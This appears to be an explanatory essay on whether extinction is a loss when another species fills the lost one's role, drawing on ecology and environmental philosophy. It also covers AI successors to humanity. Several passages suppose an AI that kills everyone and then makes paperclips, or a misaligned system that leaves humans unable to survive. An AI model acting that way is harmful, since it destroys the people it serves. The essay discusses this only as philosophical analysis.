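# Does an extinction matter if another species takes the place of the one lost?

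## What it means for a species to be replaced

A species goes extinct when its last member dies. Sometimes no other species takes over its role. In other cases, another species eats the same food or does the same work, and a visitor who did not know the history might not notice the loss. Ecologists study such replacements among plants and animals. More recently, philosophers have considered the human case, since other intelligent beings might come after humans if humans died out. Both groups of researchers ask how far a replacement reduces the loss.

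In one hypothetical case, an island bird eats the fruit of a certain tree and drops the seeds far from the parent plant. Rats reach the island and eat the bird's eggs until the species dies out. Some years later, a different bird arrives from the mainland, eats the same fruit and scatters the seeds, so the trees keep spreading. In a second case, a pandemic kills every human, and several million years later another line of animals develops language, science and cities. What did the world lose in each case?

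On the island, individual birds lost the rest of their lives. The trees went some years without an animal to carry their seeds, until the newcomer took over. Ecologists would say that it filled part of the old bird's niche, meaning the conditions a species needs and the role it plays in its ecosystem. But the newcomer does not bring back the old bird's particular song and habits. The human case involves the same kinds of loss and replacement, but people disagree much more about how to weigh them. Billions of people lost their lives, and nobody did science or made music for millions of years, until others took them up again. *Homo sapiens* remained extinct. People who think humanity mattered for what it did will find much of that restored, while those who cared about human beings as such will find very little restored.

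The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that scientists declare a species extinct when its last individual has died, as they did with the dodo. By this definition, a species is extinct whether or not another takes its place. But when writing about humanity, many writers include what comes afterwards in the meaning of "extinct", so the terms need some care.

### Extinction with and without successors

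In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2023) calls the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* "terminal extinction". "Final extinction" also requires that no successors take humanity's place. If people used genetic engineering to produce a new species and the remaining *Homo sapiens* gradually died out, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. The same would be true if humanity died out and a population of intelligent machines it had made survived.

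A successor in this sense is whatever comes after, whether or not it is any good. Torres gives the example of an artificial intelligence that kills everyone and then does nothing but make paperclips. Humanity has left a successor, so final extinction has not happened, though few people would find that reassuring. For such cases Torres adds the term normative extinction, which means that humanity has successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Unlike the first two terms, this one depends on a judgment about what a successor ought to be like, so two people could agree on every fact about the paperclip maker and still disagree about whether normative extinction had occurred.

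Terminal extinction is complete when the last human dies, barring some later technology that could bring the species back. Whether the extinction is also final may remain unsettled for a very long time. In the pandemic story, it would have looked final for millions of years before turning out not to be.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Torres compares these to dying and being dead. A person may fear a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or may mind both. Likewise, someone who says that human extinction would be terrible may be thinking of eight billion deaths, the centuries without people that would follow, or both.

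Nearly everyone accepts that extinction would be bad to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres sorts the positions in the debate by what their holders believe beyond this.

Equivalence theorists hold that extinction is bad only if the process of going extinct is bad, so they would find nothing bad in an extinction that came about because everyone freely chose to have no children. A common reason is that after the last death, nobody is left to be harmed by humanity's absence. Further-loss theorists think that being extinct is, or can be, bad as well, because the world then lacks things it would otherwise have had, perhaps happy lives, or science and art. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave this position its best-known form when he compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference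 between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war. Pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Some are pessimists about life in general, others point to how much people actually suffer, and others are concerned about the rest of nature. Most of them still oppose killing anyone to bring extinction about.

Torres pictures the disagreement as a graph that plots the badness of a catastrophe against the number of deaths. Most parties draw much the same rising line up to the last death. At that point the equivalence theorist's line goes flat, the further-loss theorist's jumps, perhaps enormously, and the pro-extinctionist's turns down.

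Replacement bears on these positions very unequally:

- On an equivalence view a successor has almost nothing to make good, since it cannot give the dead their lives back and the empty world after them was never part of the badness.
- On a further-loss view a successor may supply some of the very things whose absence made being extinct bad, so the size of the loss can depend heavily on whether one comes.
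- On a pro-extinctionist view a successor cannot compensate for a loss, because being extinct was an improvement; it can only spoil the improvement, by suffering or doing damage as people did.

So replacement matters mostly to people who hold some further-loss view, but it has some relevance to others. An equivalence theorist will care a great deal about how a replacement comes about, since going extinct would be horrific if machines killed everyone. Torres also argues that the last generation might suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because they would know that everything was about to end. If so, a firm belief that someone would carry on might console them a little, or enrage them if that successor was to blame. A successor would also be a serious matter for at least one pro-extinctionist, the nineteenth-century German pessimist Eduard von Hartmann. He hoped that science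 would eventually find a way to end all life in the universe, so a new thinking species would mean that his goal had not been reached.

The distinction between going extinct and being extinct also applies to the island bird. It was going extinct while its eggs were being eaten and its flock was shrinking, and it was extinct once the island had none left. The newcomer from the mainland changes only what the island is like after the extinction, by scattering seeds as the lost bird did, and it does not bring that bird back.

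### Who counts as human

Much of the literature on human extinction defines "human" or "humanity" broadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped establish the study of risks to humanity's survival, uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, as Torres quotes them, apply "human" to *Homo sapiens* and also to "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have", including non-biological ones. Moral status means roughly how much a being's interests count in their own right. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on the same risks, also includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to.

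Under either of the first two definitions, every *Homo sapiens* could die without human extinction occurring. An artificial intelligence that destroyed its makers would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so Bostrom's "humanity" would still exist. If it also had a moral status comparable to ours and counted as our descendant, Greaves and MacAskill's "humans" would still exist too. Torres grants that people who use these broad definitions can still call this a horrible catastrophe, given the eight billion deaths, but they could not call it human extinction.

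The broad definitions also give different results in the pandemic story. The animals that build cities millions of years later are intelligent and come from Earth, so they count as "humanity" under Bostrom's definition, whether or not he had such a case in mind. They are not our descendants, so they are not "human" under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, however wise and happy they may be. Visitors from another star meet neither definition. Torres supplies a minimal definition of extinction, on which humanity has gone extinct if it had members at one time and has none at some later time. Combining this with Bostrom's definition has an odd result, since humanity would have gone extinct with the pandemic and come back into existence with a different animal.

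Other writers use a narrower test. The computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider AI systems powerful enough to transform the Earth in ways that people could not stop. They call such a system misaligned if its deployment would leave the human species unable to survive. A system that wiped out *Homo sapiens* and then founded a splendid civilisation would still be misaligned by this test. Critch and Krueger focus on the survival of the species because it is a fairly concrete outcome and most people agree that it is important. They do not offer the test as a theory of what matters, and they allow that a different threshold might suit other purposes.

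Finneron-Burns argues from what matters, defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would end if a virus took away everyone's ability to reason, or if a disaster left a single couple barely surviving, even though *Homo sapiens* would still exist. It would also end if machines replaced people, even if the machines could do everything that people can. She suspects that writers such as Bostrom and Ord are concerned only with what human beings can do, not with human beings themselves.

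A definition can settle the matter without anyone noticing. Two people may both say that we must prevent human extinction, but one may mean that *Homo sapiens* must survive, while the other would be content, or even pleased, to see a worthy successor take over. Torres goes further and claims that many prominent people who warn about extinction from AI, including some who signed a well-known public statement on it in 2023, do not ultimately care whether *Homo sapiens* survives. That is an opinion writer's interpretation of other people's motives, and a broad definition is weak evidence for it. Someone can define "human" broadly to include our distant descendants and still very much want today's people and their grandchildren to live.

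The narrow definitions can also assume an answer to whether replacement matters. Finneron-Burns concludes that, on her account, intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction. Her definition alone doesn't support this conclusion, because one could agree that humanity ends when machines replace it and still think a world of flourishing machines better than an empty one. She also needs a claim about value. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that it matters to us that our own kind does the things intelligent life does, but this claim needs an argument separate from the definition.

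The definition of "humanity" can change which family of views a person belongs to, even if what the person wants stays the same. Suppose someone wants the future to hold as much happiness as possible and thinks that artificial beings would be happier than people. Under a broad definition, this person is a further-loss theorist who would mourn humanity's extinction. Under a narrow one, Torres observes, some such views look more like pro-extinctionism. It is safer to use "terminal extinction" for the end of *Homo sapiens*, and then to ask separately what a successor would be worth.

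### Replacements that depend on the extinction

A counterfactual replacement is a species that exists, or has the resources it has, only because another species died out. Suppose a farmer gives up a field, and her neighbour already harvests ten tonnes of wheat a year from the next one. Those ten tonnes replace nothing, because he would have grown them anyway. But if he also ploughs the abandoned field and gets eight tonnes from it, those eight tonnes do replace part of what she used to grow, because he could grow them only after she gave up the field.

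If the mainland bird had lived on the island all along, eating other fruit, only the seeds it carries because the old bird is gone should count as making up for the loss. Similarly, a civilisation in a distant galaxy would flourish or fail whether or not people survived, so its happiness cannot make up for human extinction. If that civilisation later settled planets that people would otherwise have settled, whatever it did there would be a replacement. A new intelligent species on Earth would qualify if the continued presence of people would have kept it from evolving, which seems likely. Machines are harder to classify, because people might have built them and lived beside them. In that case, the replacement consists only of what the machines can do with the resources that people would have kept.

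This way of counting suits anyone who cares about how much good the future contains, but it is less suited to someone who mainly wants the universe always to contain beings that can tell right from wrong. For that person, the distant civilisation makes the extinction less bad even though it replaces nobody, just as the neighbour's old field reassures a villager who only wants some wheat to grow in the valley.

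The rest of the discussion depends on three questions: would a replacement come, would it come only because of the extinction, and would it make up for the loss? The first two are factual, and ecology, evolution and astronomy provide some evidence on them, though it is thin. Such evidence could not settle the third alone, because the answer also depends on what was valuable about the lost species. The answers can differ within a single case. The mainland bird may be certain to reach the island, but it may have been coming anyway, with or without the rats. It may also scatter the seeds perfectly yet do nothing for someone who loved the old bird's song.

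## When another species takes over an extinct species' ecological role

Ecologists sometimes say that a new species has filled the niche of a lost one. "Niche" has had at least three meanings, so the claim may be true in one sense and false in another.

In 1917, the American zoologist Joseph Grinnell used "niche" to mean roughly the habitat a species lives in, together with the habits that suit it to that habitat. Ten years later, the English ecologist Charles Elton used the word for an animal's role in its community, especially what it eats and what eats it. He illustrated this with Africa's two rhinoceroses. The white rhino crops grass with its broad mouth, while the black rhino uses its pointed lip to pick leaves from thorny bushes, so they have different niches even where they live side by side. In 1957, the British-born ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson defined the niche geometrically,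 using a space with one axis for each condition that affects survival, such as temperature, moisture or the size of the available food. A species' niche is the region of that space in which it can keep up its numbers.

Suppose the lost island bird lived everywhere from the beach to the mountain top, where the temperature falls to 5°C, and the newcomer from the mainland dies below 15°C. The newcomer eats the same fruit and drops the same seeds, so it fills the old bird's role in Elton's sense. But it covers only part of the old bird's region in Hutchinson's space, and the trees near the summit still have nothing to carry their seeds. If it also keeps to the coastal scrub while the old bird preferred forest, it has not filled the old bird's niche in Grinnell's sense either.

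Most research on replacement uses something close to Elton's sense. Researchers describe an animal by traits such as weight and diet, then look for another animal with similar traits. This is a practical way to study extinct species, but traits only indicate what an animal could do to its surroundings, not what it did or how many of the animals there were.

### Survivors that already do the same work

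Sometimes species already present can fill an extinct species' role. Ecologists call species that play much the same role functionally redundant. When one dies out, the others may eat its food and spread into its range.

*The Late‐Quaternary Extinctions Gave Rise to Functionally Novel Herbivore Assemblages* (Schowanek, Davis and colleagues, 2025) helps show how much redundancy there was among large plant-eating mammals. It lists 502 wild species weighing at least 10 kg that lived at some time in the last 130,000 years, 200 of which are extinct. It sorts all 502 into 24 functional types by weight, diet and whether they lived on land, in trees or partly in water. Worldwide, the extinctions removed about 40 per cent of the species but only two of the types, or 8 per cent.

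That is less reassuring than it sounds because the types are broad, so at least one member of each is more likely to survive. The survivors may also live on a different continent from the extinct species, as elephants in Botswana do, and so can't fill its role of knocking down trees in Texas.

To see what had happened locally, Schowanek and colleagues divided the land into cells about 100 km across. For each cell, they compared today's mix of types with an estimate of the mix that would live there if people had never affected any species' range. Their measure of difference was the squared chord distance:

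*d* = Σ(√*p* − √*q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of a cell's species that belong to a given type in the two mixes, and the sum runs over all types. A score of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 2 means they have no type in common. If a cell's species would have been split evenly between two types, but every species of one type is missing, the score is about 0.59.

Schowanek and colleagues called a cell's herbivores functionally novel if the score reached 0.57, the smallest average difference they found between the large herbivore communities of Africa's rainforests, savannas and deserts. By this test, 47 per cent of cells are novel. The percentage depends heavily on the threshold, since a threshold of 0.4 gives 64 per cent and one of 0.81 gives 23 per cent. Twenty-three of the 24 types now occupy less land than they would have without human influence. Plenty of species could have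 replaced the lost ones, but on the whole they have not spread into the places the lost ones left. Hunting and farming may well have held many of them back.

### New species that evolve into the gap

The best-known case of evolution refilling ecological roles followed the extinction of all dinosaurs except birds 66 million years ago. Mammals filled many of the dinosaurs' niches, according to Live Science's *When humans are gone, what animals might evolve to have our smarts*. In *What species would become dominant on Earth if humans died out?*, the biologist Bussiere (2016) points out that the small, shrew-like survivors had descendants as different from them as cave bears, mastodons and whales.

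Mammals eventually filled the dinosaurs' roles in a broad sense, since the land again had very large plant-eaters and large predators to hunt them. Davis, Faurby and Svenning (2018), in *Mammal diversity will take millions of years to recover*, note that the largest land mammals took more than 10 million years to evolve from the size of a horse to the size of an elephant. If the dinosaurs had been keeping mammals small, as palaeontologists commonly suppose, then the big mammals were a counterfactual replacement, because they could evolve only once the dinosaurs were gone.

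### A similar bird evolves twice

Evolution can work much faster when the ancestral stock still lives nearby. The Aldabra atoll in the Seychelles has a flightless rail, a ground-dwelling bird whose closest relatives live in Madagascar and can still fly. Hume and Martill argue in *Repeated evolution of flightlessness in Dryolimnas rails* that rails have lost the ability to fly on Aldabra at least twice.

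Hume and Martill compared three fossil bones with the skeletons of modern rails. Two are wing bones from before the sea last covered the whole atoll, and they are almost indistinguishable from the wing bones of today's flightless rail. The flooding happened sometime between about 136,000 and 118,000 years ago, and a flightless land bird could not have escaped it. The third fossil, part of a leg bone from a deposit about 100,000 years old, is sturdy in the way typical of rails that have lost the ability to fly. They conclude that rails flew in again from Madagascar after the atoll re-emerged, and again became flightless.

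Three bones are limited evidence, and geologists inferred the age of the later deposit rather than measuring it. But the main conclusion hardly depends on the leg bone. If the old wing bones came from a flightless bird and the sea covered the whole atoll, the flightless rail on Aldabra today must descend from later arrivals. The leg bone matters more for the speed of the change, because it suggests that the newcomers had largely lost their flight within a few tens of thousands of years. Genetic and anatomical work on the living bird also suggests a fast change. The University of Kent's *New research into flightlessness in the Aldabra rail* (2020) describes the rail's loss of flight as among the fastest documented in birds.

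The same is unlikely for most species. Rails often reach remote islands, and they lose flight unusually readily. More than a quarter of living rail species are flightless, according to *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail*. Among Aldabra's other animals, the flood wiped out a petrel, a duck and a horned crocodile that lived nowhere else. Giant tortoises, which can float across open sea, recolonised the atoll, as did an iguana and some smaller lizards. The iguana and most of the lizards later died out again, and Hume and Martill suspect rats were to blame.

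### Substitutes that people introduce

People can also introduce a replacement deliberately. On small islands off Mauritius, conservationists have released giant tortoises from Aldabra to graze and carry seeds, as the extinct Mauritian tortoises did. Most introductions of large animals had other purposes. Settlers and hunters wanted livestock, transport or game, and some of the animals went wild.

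Lundgren, Ramp and colleagues, in *Introduced herbivores restore Late Pleistocene ecological functions*, tested how closely introduced plant-eating mammals resemble extinct ones. They dated the start of the Late Pleistocene to about 130,000 years ago, before people had caused widespread extinctions. Their list contained 427 plant-eating mammals of at least 10 kg, of which 160 had become extinct, and 33 species that people had established on new continents. They recorded each species' weight, diet, habitat, foot structure and method of digestion.

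These traits gave every species a position in an abstract "trait space", where similar animals sit close together. The volume that a continent's species occupy is a measure of how varied their possible roles are. Extinctions shrank this volume by 62 per cent worldwide, and introduced species made up an average of 39 per cent of the loss. Lundgren and colleagues also looked for each introduced animal's closest match on its new continent, among species of similar weight from similar climates. For 64 per cent of them the closest match was an extinct species rather than a living one. The four continents that lost the most species differ a good deal:

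| Continent | Large herbivore species lost | Lost trait volume made up by introductions | Introduced species closest to an extinct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 64% | 100%, plus a further 30% beyond the old volume | 93% |
| South America | 65% | 47% | 86% |
| North America | 67% | 17% | 74% |
| Europe | 56% | 22% | 50% |

Australia raises the worldwide average, but its figure is easy to misread because trait volume grows whenever a continent gains an unusual animal, whether or not anything like it lived there before. Australia received ruminants, such as cattle and buffalo, which digest plants more thoroughly than kangaroos do. It also received two grazers about 200 kg heavier than any grazing species it had lost. So its herbivores are now as varied as they once were, but in different ways. *After the mammoths*, a review of the Pleistocene extinctions, also distinguishes restoring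 the range of functions from restoring the old mixture of them.

A simpler count shows less restoration. Lundgren and colleagues grouped animals by diet and weight class and found that the continents had lost 51 such groups between them and that introductions had restored 14. Even this count can overstate restoration. It uses a single species list for each continent, so a population in one corner counts as restoring the group across the whole continent.

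There is some direct evidence that introduced herbivores benefit their new ecosystems. In the deserts of North America, wild burros graze and trample fast-growing marsh plants, which keeps pools open for native fish and an endangered frog. Extinct relatives of the burro had similar traits, so they may have done the same. In a long-running field experiment in northern Australia, water buffalo ate enough coarse grass to reduce wildfires and help young trees survive. Nobody knows whether any of Australia's extinct animals had that effect. Fossils also provide little evidence of whether extinct herbivores moved in herds or how far they travelled, both of which would have affected the plants around them.

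### How long recovery takes

Without human help, replacement can take an extremely long time. James Kirchner and Anne Weil studied the delay in the fossil record between extinctions and the appearance of new forms of life. Kirchner has worked with a catalogue of marine animals that covers 530 million years. According to a release from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), they found that recovery took about 10 million years on average. Surprisingly, recovery from much smaller extinctions took about as long as recovery from those that wiped out most life on Earth.

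Palaeontologists had often blamed slow recovery from mass extinctions on a damaged environment. The University of Texas at Austin's *Evolution imposes speed limit on recovery after mass extinctions* (2019) reports research on the aftermath of the asteroid strike that killed the dinosaurs, which suggests that evolution itself causes the delay. This makes sense if many ecological roles depend on other species. No bird can specialise in eating a fruit until some plant produces it, so a mass extinction does not leave a full set of empty roles for new species to fill.

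Kirchner and Weil counted families and genera, which are groups of related species. These counts don't show when something first resumed a particular role, so the 10 million years is not the time needed to refill any one role. The rails of Aldabra, for example, refilled theirs in less time.

Davis and colleagues asked how long mammals would need to regain the evolutionary history they have lost. Biologists measure this history by adding up the lengths, in years, of the branches on a family tree of species. Losing a species with a close living relative removes only a short branch. The pygmy sloth, for example, has about 8,900 years of history that it shares with no other living species. If it went extinct, the other 5,418 mammal species would together make up that loss in less than two years, because each adds a year of history for every year it survives. The aardvark is the only surviving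 member of its order, and its extinction would remove more than 75 million years of history, which would take nearly 14,000 years to make up at the same rate.

This kind of recovery is measured by totals. Davis and colleagues say that no new pygmy sloth would evolve in those two years, and that nothing would have restored the extinct sloth's ecological functions.

Mammals have lost more than 300 species and over 2.5 billion years of evolutionary history since the Late Pleistocene extinctions began. Davis and colleagues modelled an optimistic future in which conservation continues as it is for 50 years and extinctions then fall to their natural rate. If new species also appeared at their natural rate, mammals would need 5 to 7 million years to regain the lost evolutionary history. Recovery within 500,000 years would require species to split so quickly that there would be more than 22,000 mammal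 species, about 6,000 of them rats and their relatives.

Many new species of rat would do little to fill the lost roles, because closely related species tend to be alike. Davis and colleagues compare 500 species that have been diverging for one million years with two species that split 250 million years ago. Each set represents 500 million years of evolutionary history, but if traits change by random drift, the expected variation among the 500 species is only 1/250 of that between the two. They therefore expect ecological functions to recover even more slowly than evolutionary history. In one of their simulations, all extinctions stopped immediately and evolutionary history recovered within 500,000 years, but the typical body size of mammals took 4 to 5 million years to return to its earlier level.

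Distance from a source of colonists also matters. *The macroevolutionary impact of recent and imminent mammal extinctions on Madagascar* estimates how long the island's mammal diversity would take to recover at natural rates of extinction, colonisation and species formation. Madagascar would need 1.6 million years to regain the number of bat species it had when people arrived, and 2.9 million years for its other land mammals. If the species now under threat also die out, recovery would take 2.9 million years for bats and 23 million for the others. Bats can fly to the island and account for 28 of the 33 known colonisations by mammals, but lemurs have no comparable supply of relatives overseas to replace a lost species.

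### Hippos in place of a South American notoungulate

An extinct species' role can also be filled again within a few decades, but its evolutionary history stays lost. South America once had notoungulates, an order of hoofed mammals that lived nowhere else. One of them, *Trigonodops lopesi*, spent part of its time in water. The whole order is now extinct, but the continent has wild hippos, which people brought from Africa.

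Lundgren and colleagues found that hippos closely resemble *Trigonodops* in weight, diet, habitat and foot structure, but differ in digestion, which affects which plants an animal can live on and what nutrients its dung contains. Hippos may therefore graze and churn up the riverbanks much as *Trigonodops* did, while moving nutrients between land and water differently. This is a prediction from their traits, since the ecological effects of hippos in South America were still unknown when Lundgren and colleagues wrote. Hippos are slightly more similar overall to a giant extinct llama, which differed from them mainly in living on dry land, so they may fill part of each extinct animal's role.

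None of the notoungulates' evolutionary history has come back. Hippos belong to a different branch of the mammal family tree, which already existed in Africa, so moving some of them across the Atlantic added no evolutionary history. Over millions of years, mammals may evolve as much new history as was lost with the notoungulates, but it will belong to other lineages. Most of the grazing along the riverbanks, however, may already have resumed wherever the hippos live.

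## Whether a species with a substitute is still a loss

Hippos are an imperfect substitute for the extinct notoungulate. To see the most a replacement could make up for, suppose that the newcomer on the island fills the old bird's ecological role completely. It eats the same fruit, carries the seeds all the way to the summit, and is eaten by the same hawks. Every other species there fares as it did before.

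Whether the old bird's extinction is still a loss depends on what made it bad. *The ethics of species extinctions* (Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, 2023) reviews the reasons philosophers have given for thinking extinctions are bad. A perfect ecological substitute removes some of these reasons completely and hardly weakens others.

### Usefulness, welfare, diversity and history

Some species matter because they help to keep an ecosystem working. The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich compared species to the rivets in an aeroplane's wing. The plane can lose a few, but nobody knows how many, so it is reckless to keep removing them. But rivets are easy to replace, and anyone who valued the lost species only as a rivet should be content with its substitute. According to the College of Charleston's outline, *Rolston, Duties to Endangered Species (1985)*, the American philosopher Holmes Rolston objected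 that the comparison gives people a reason to keep enough variety to prevent a crash, but no reason to care about any particular species.

Other uses have nothing to do with a species' ecological role. The old bird's blood might have contained a compound, absent from the newcomer's, that would have led to a new drug. The benefit of keeping such possibilities open is called option value. Wienhues and colleagues note that even option value allows for substitution, if people can get the same result in another way. But nobody knows what most species would have offered. The philosopher Elliott Sober criticised appeals to unknown uses as arguments from ignorance. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, replies that they are arguments from probability. If he is right, replacing a species with a perfect ecological substitute still means a small loss of option value,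 because people have one fewer species in which to find something useful.

Judging by the welfare of individual animals gives a different result. Faria, in *What (if anything) makes extinction bad?*, argues that death, not extinction, harms animals. The last bird of the original species lost no more by dying than each bird that died before it. (The philosopher Nicholas Agar would disagree, since he thinks an animal's interests extend to other members of its species, which it needs for such things as mating.) A substitute cannot help the dead birds, so the welfare of the living animals is what matters afterwards.

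Suppose the lost bird laid two eggs a year and usually raised both chicks, while its replacement lays twelve and ten of the chicks starve. The replacement spreads seeds exactly as the lost bird did, but the island now contains more suffering. Faria thinks most wild animals have short and painful lives, because most species produce far more young than can survive. If she is right, a perfect ecological substitute could be worse than the species it replaced, and even worse than no substitute.

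Whether diversity has fallen depends on the area counted. The island had one species of fruit-eating bird before the extinction and has one now, but the world had two, one on the island and one on the mainland, and now has one. The world's count would recover only if the substitute evolved into a new species. This matters to people who value variety for its own sake, as the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess did. They would regret a world in which a few widespread species had replaced thousands of local ones, even if every ecosystem still worked.

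The total amount of evolutionary history can recover, as it soon would after the loss of the pygmy sloth, but the lost branch would not grow back. Whether that is a loss depends on why one cares about evolutionary history. Someone who wants the tree of life to have many long branches can wait for the total to recover. Brendan Cline, another philosopher whom Wienhues and colleagues discuss, cares about what he calls irreplaceable design, the particular solutions to the problems of living that a species' members embody after long evolution. The old bird's way of opening fruit is lost even if the newcomer has a different way that is equally ingenious.

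### Rolston on opening and closing doors

Rolston thinks that species are valuable in themselves, whether or not anyone notices. In *Duties to Endangered Species* (1995), he gives the example of the tidal shore beggar's-tick, a rare relative of some common weeds. It has no known use and probably does little for its ecosystem, but he thinks people still have a duty not to destroy it.

Rolston sees a species as a form of life that passes through its members. When one rhododendron dies, another grows from seed, but if Chapman's rhododendron, an endangered shrub of the south-eastern United States, goes extinct, no more can grow and nothing can ever descend from it. He calls wiping out a species "superkilling" because it ends a lineage many millennia old, rather than one plant's life of a few years.

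This seems to make all extinctions terrible, including those that happened before there were people. By Rolston's figure, 98 per cent of the species that have ever lived are extinct. He avoids the conclusion by distinguishing extinctions by their cause. In a natural extinction, he says, a species no longer suits its habitat and others appear in its place, as part of a normal turnover that has increased the number of species over time. People often destroy species that still suit their habitats, supply nothing new, and may damage the surroundings in which new species could have formed. He compares the difference to that between death from natural causes and murder. So he holds that people owe it to species not to cause their extinction, though other considerations can override this duty, as with pests and disease organisms. He finds no such duty to save species from natural extinction.

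Suppose people wipe out a species and new ones evolve in its place. If human-caused extinction is bad because it rules out future possibilities, this extinction should be harmless, or nearly so.

But whether a lost species is replaced is only loosely connected to who caused the extinction. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was natural, and it permanently ended many lines of descent. If people had caused the flood that submerged the Aldabra atoll, rails could still have flown in from Madagascar once it was dry again. Replacement depends on whether relatives or competitors survive, whether they can reach the place, and whether it is still fit to live in. These conditions are often not met when people cause extinctions, because people are changing habitats and destroying many species at the same time. That is a strong argument against mass extinction and habitat destruction, but a weaker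 one against the loss of a single island bird whose successor already lives there.

The comparison with murder gives the opposite answer. Murder is not excused because someone equally good takes over the victim's job. If wiping out a species is like murder, the arrival of new species is no excuse either. But then whether a species is replaced no longer explains why human-caused extinction is wrong, and Rolston needs to show that a species is the kind of thing that people can wrong. His idea of superkilling does not separate human-caused from natural extinction either, because a natural extinction also ends a story of many millennia, unless the species has gradually turned into another.

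It helps to ask separately how bad an extinction is and whether anyone acted wrongly. Wienhues and colleagues mention a view on which extinctions are similarly bad whatever their cause. Someone who accepts it can still blame people for the extinctions they cause. A person killed by a falling tree loses as much as one murdered with an axe, but only the murder is a crime. On this approach, new species may eventually make up for some of what the world lost, but that would not mean people were entitled to destroy the old one.

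### Elliot on perfect copies

*Faking Nature* (Elliot, 1982) is about places, but its argument applies directly to substitute species. Elliot describes a company that wants to clear some sand dunes and mine them for rutile, a mineral, and promises to put everything back afterwards. He calls the claim that this would fully make up for the damage the "restoration thesis". He supposes, contrary to fact, that the company could restore the dunes so well that even a close inspection would find no trace of the mine. He concedes that the restoration thesis would seem to be true if the dunes were valuable only for the plants, animals and landforms on them. But he thinks their value also depends on how they came about, and that part of it comes from people not having shaped them.

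Elliot supports this with examples from art. In one, the council wants to lay a sewer through his garden, where a sculpture is too fragile to move, and an engineer offers to replace the sculpture with an exact replica. Elliot would not accept this as full compensation. He also would not be satisfied with a perfect copy of a lost Vermeer if someone had promised him a real one.

Elliot rejects the objection that two things alike in every detail must be equally valuable, because it assumes that history does not count. In another of his examples, he treasures a delicate carving until he learns that its maker used the bone of a person killed for the purpose. He can no longer value the carving as he did, though the object itself has not changed.

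He claims only that even a perfect restoration lacks something, whether or not anyone finds out. If a thief secretly swaps a Vermeer for a perfect copy, the owner has lost something without knowing it. He does not think that everything natural is good, since diseases are natural, and he agrees that a restored forest is much better than bare ground. He also accepts that there may sometimes be good enough reasons to mine the dunes anyway.

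Applied to the island, this suggests that a substitute brought in by conservationists is worth less than the bird it replaces. A newcomer that flies in unaided is a harder case. Elliot objects less to a forest that grows back by itself after people have devastated the land than to one that people replant, but he thinks it still lacks the right kind of continuity with the old forest. The newcomer would presumably fall short in the same way if people had brought the rats. If the rats had drifted over on a log, though, both the extinction and the replacement would be natural, and by Elliot's argument little or nothing would be missing. Somebody who loved the old bird would still miss it, so they must have valued more than its natural origin.

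Light (2009) thinks in *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature* that Elliot has chosen the wrong comparison for many restorations. Light distinguishes malicious restoration, in which a promise to restore serves as an excuse for destruction, from benevolent restoration, which repairs past damage without excusing it. The mining company's offer resembles forgery, but repairing a damaged wetland is more like conserving a damaged painting, which nobody considers forgery.

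Light also discusses a stand of mountain ash trees that Elliot had long admired. Elliot thought less of it when he discovered that it had been planted to replace a forest lost to fire. If the stand is a kind of fake, Light asks, what would be wrong with cutting it down and planting another fake? Light then imagines a restored area that endangered animals now use as a corridor between two wildernesses. Ripping it up and starting again would clearly mean losing something.

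Elliot can accept this, because he says only that the restored area is worth less than the original, and Light reports that Elliot allows its value to grow with time. But that growth makes his argument less useful against substitutes in the long run. The Aldabra tortoises on the islands off Mauritius are recent arrivals. If their descendants are still grazing there in 50,000 years, their history there will be mostly their own, and it may matter very little that people brought them.

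### The case against valuing species themselves

Elliot and Rolston both assume that nature has some value apart from its usefulness. The philosopher Lilly-Marlene Russow agrees but denies that this value belongs to species. Jay Odenbaugh and Levi Tenen explain her position in *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (2023), on the Blog of the APA. Russow argues that people admire the grace and beauty of individual tigers, not of the species *Panthera tigris*, and that endangered animals seem especially precious because people have fewer chances to see them.

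Russow also doubts that a species matters because of its ecological role. According to lecture slides from Manchester University, one of her test cases is Père David's deer, a Chinese species that for a long time survived only in captivity. People thought it worth keeping even though it had no role in any wild ecosystem. So for Russow, a perfect ecological substitute would also have to be as beautiful as the old bird to make up for its loss. If it was, there would be little to regret.

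Odenbaugh and Tenen think that she has missed something. Wolverines are hard to find but not endangered. If a hiker were exactly as likely to see a wolverine as some endangered animal, the endangered one would still seem special, so the chance of an encounter cannot explain the difference. They argue that a species can be beautiful as a whole, much as a piece of music is more than its separate notes. Nobody can see a whole species at once, but people find the moon beautiful without seeing its whole surface at once. If Odenbaugh and Tenen are right, the new species may be just as beautiful as the lost one and still disappoint people who valued the lost one, as a different piece of music would disappoint someone who wanted to hear the first piece again.

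According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 37 Chapter Summary*, Sober rejects several of the usual arguments for preserving species, including the claim that each extinction sets us on a course towards disaster and the preference for wild things over domesticated ones. But he also suggests that we may value nature in something like the way we value art, and for more than the pleasure and resources it provides. This analogy leaves open whether a substitute makes up for an extinction, because a museum that loses one masterpiece and gains another has still lost a masterpiece, even if its collection may be as fine as before.

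Faria goes further and denies that species have final value, meaning value for their own sake. She points out that people had wiped out the European lion by about AD 100, which made them and their livestock safer. If species had final value, the lion's extinction would be bad in at least one way, and perhaps in some circumstances people ought to bring lions back even if no person or animal would benefit. She finds both conclusions hard to believe.

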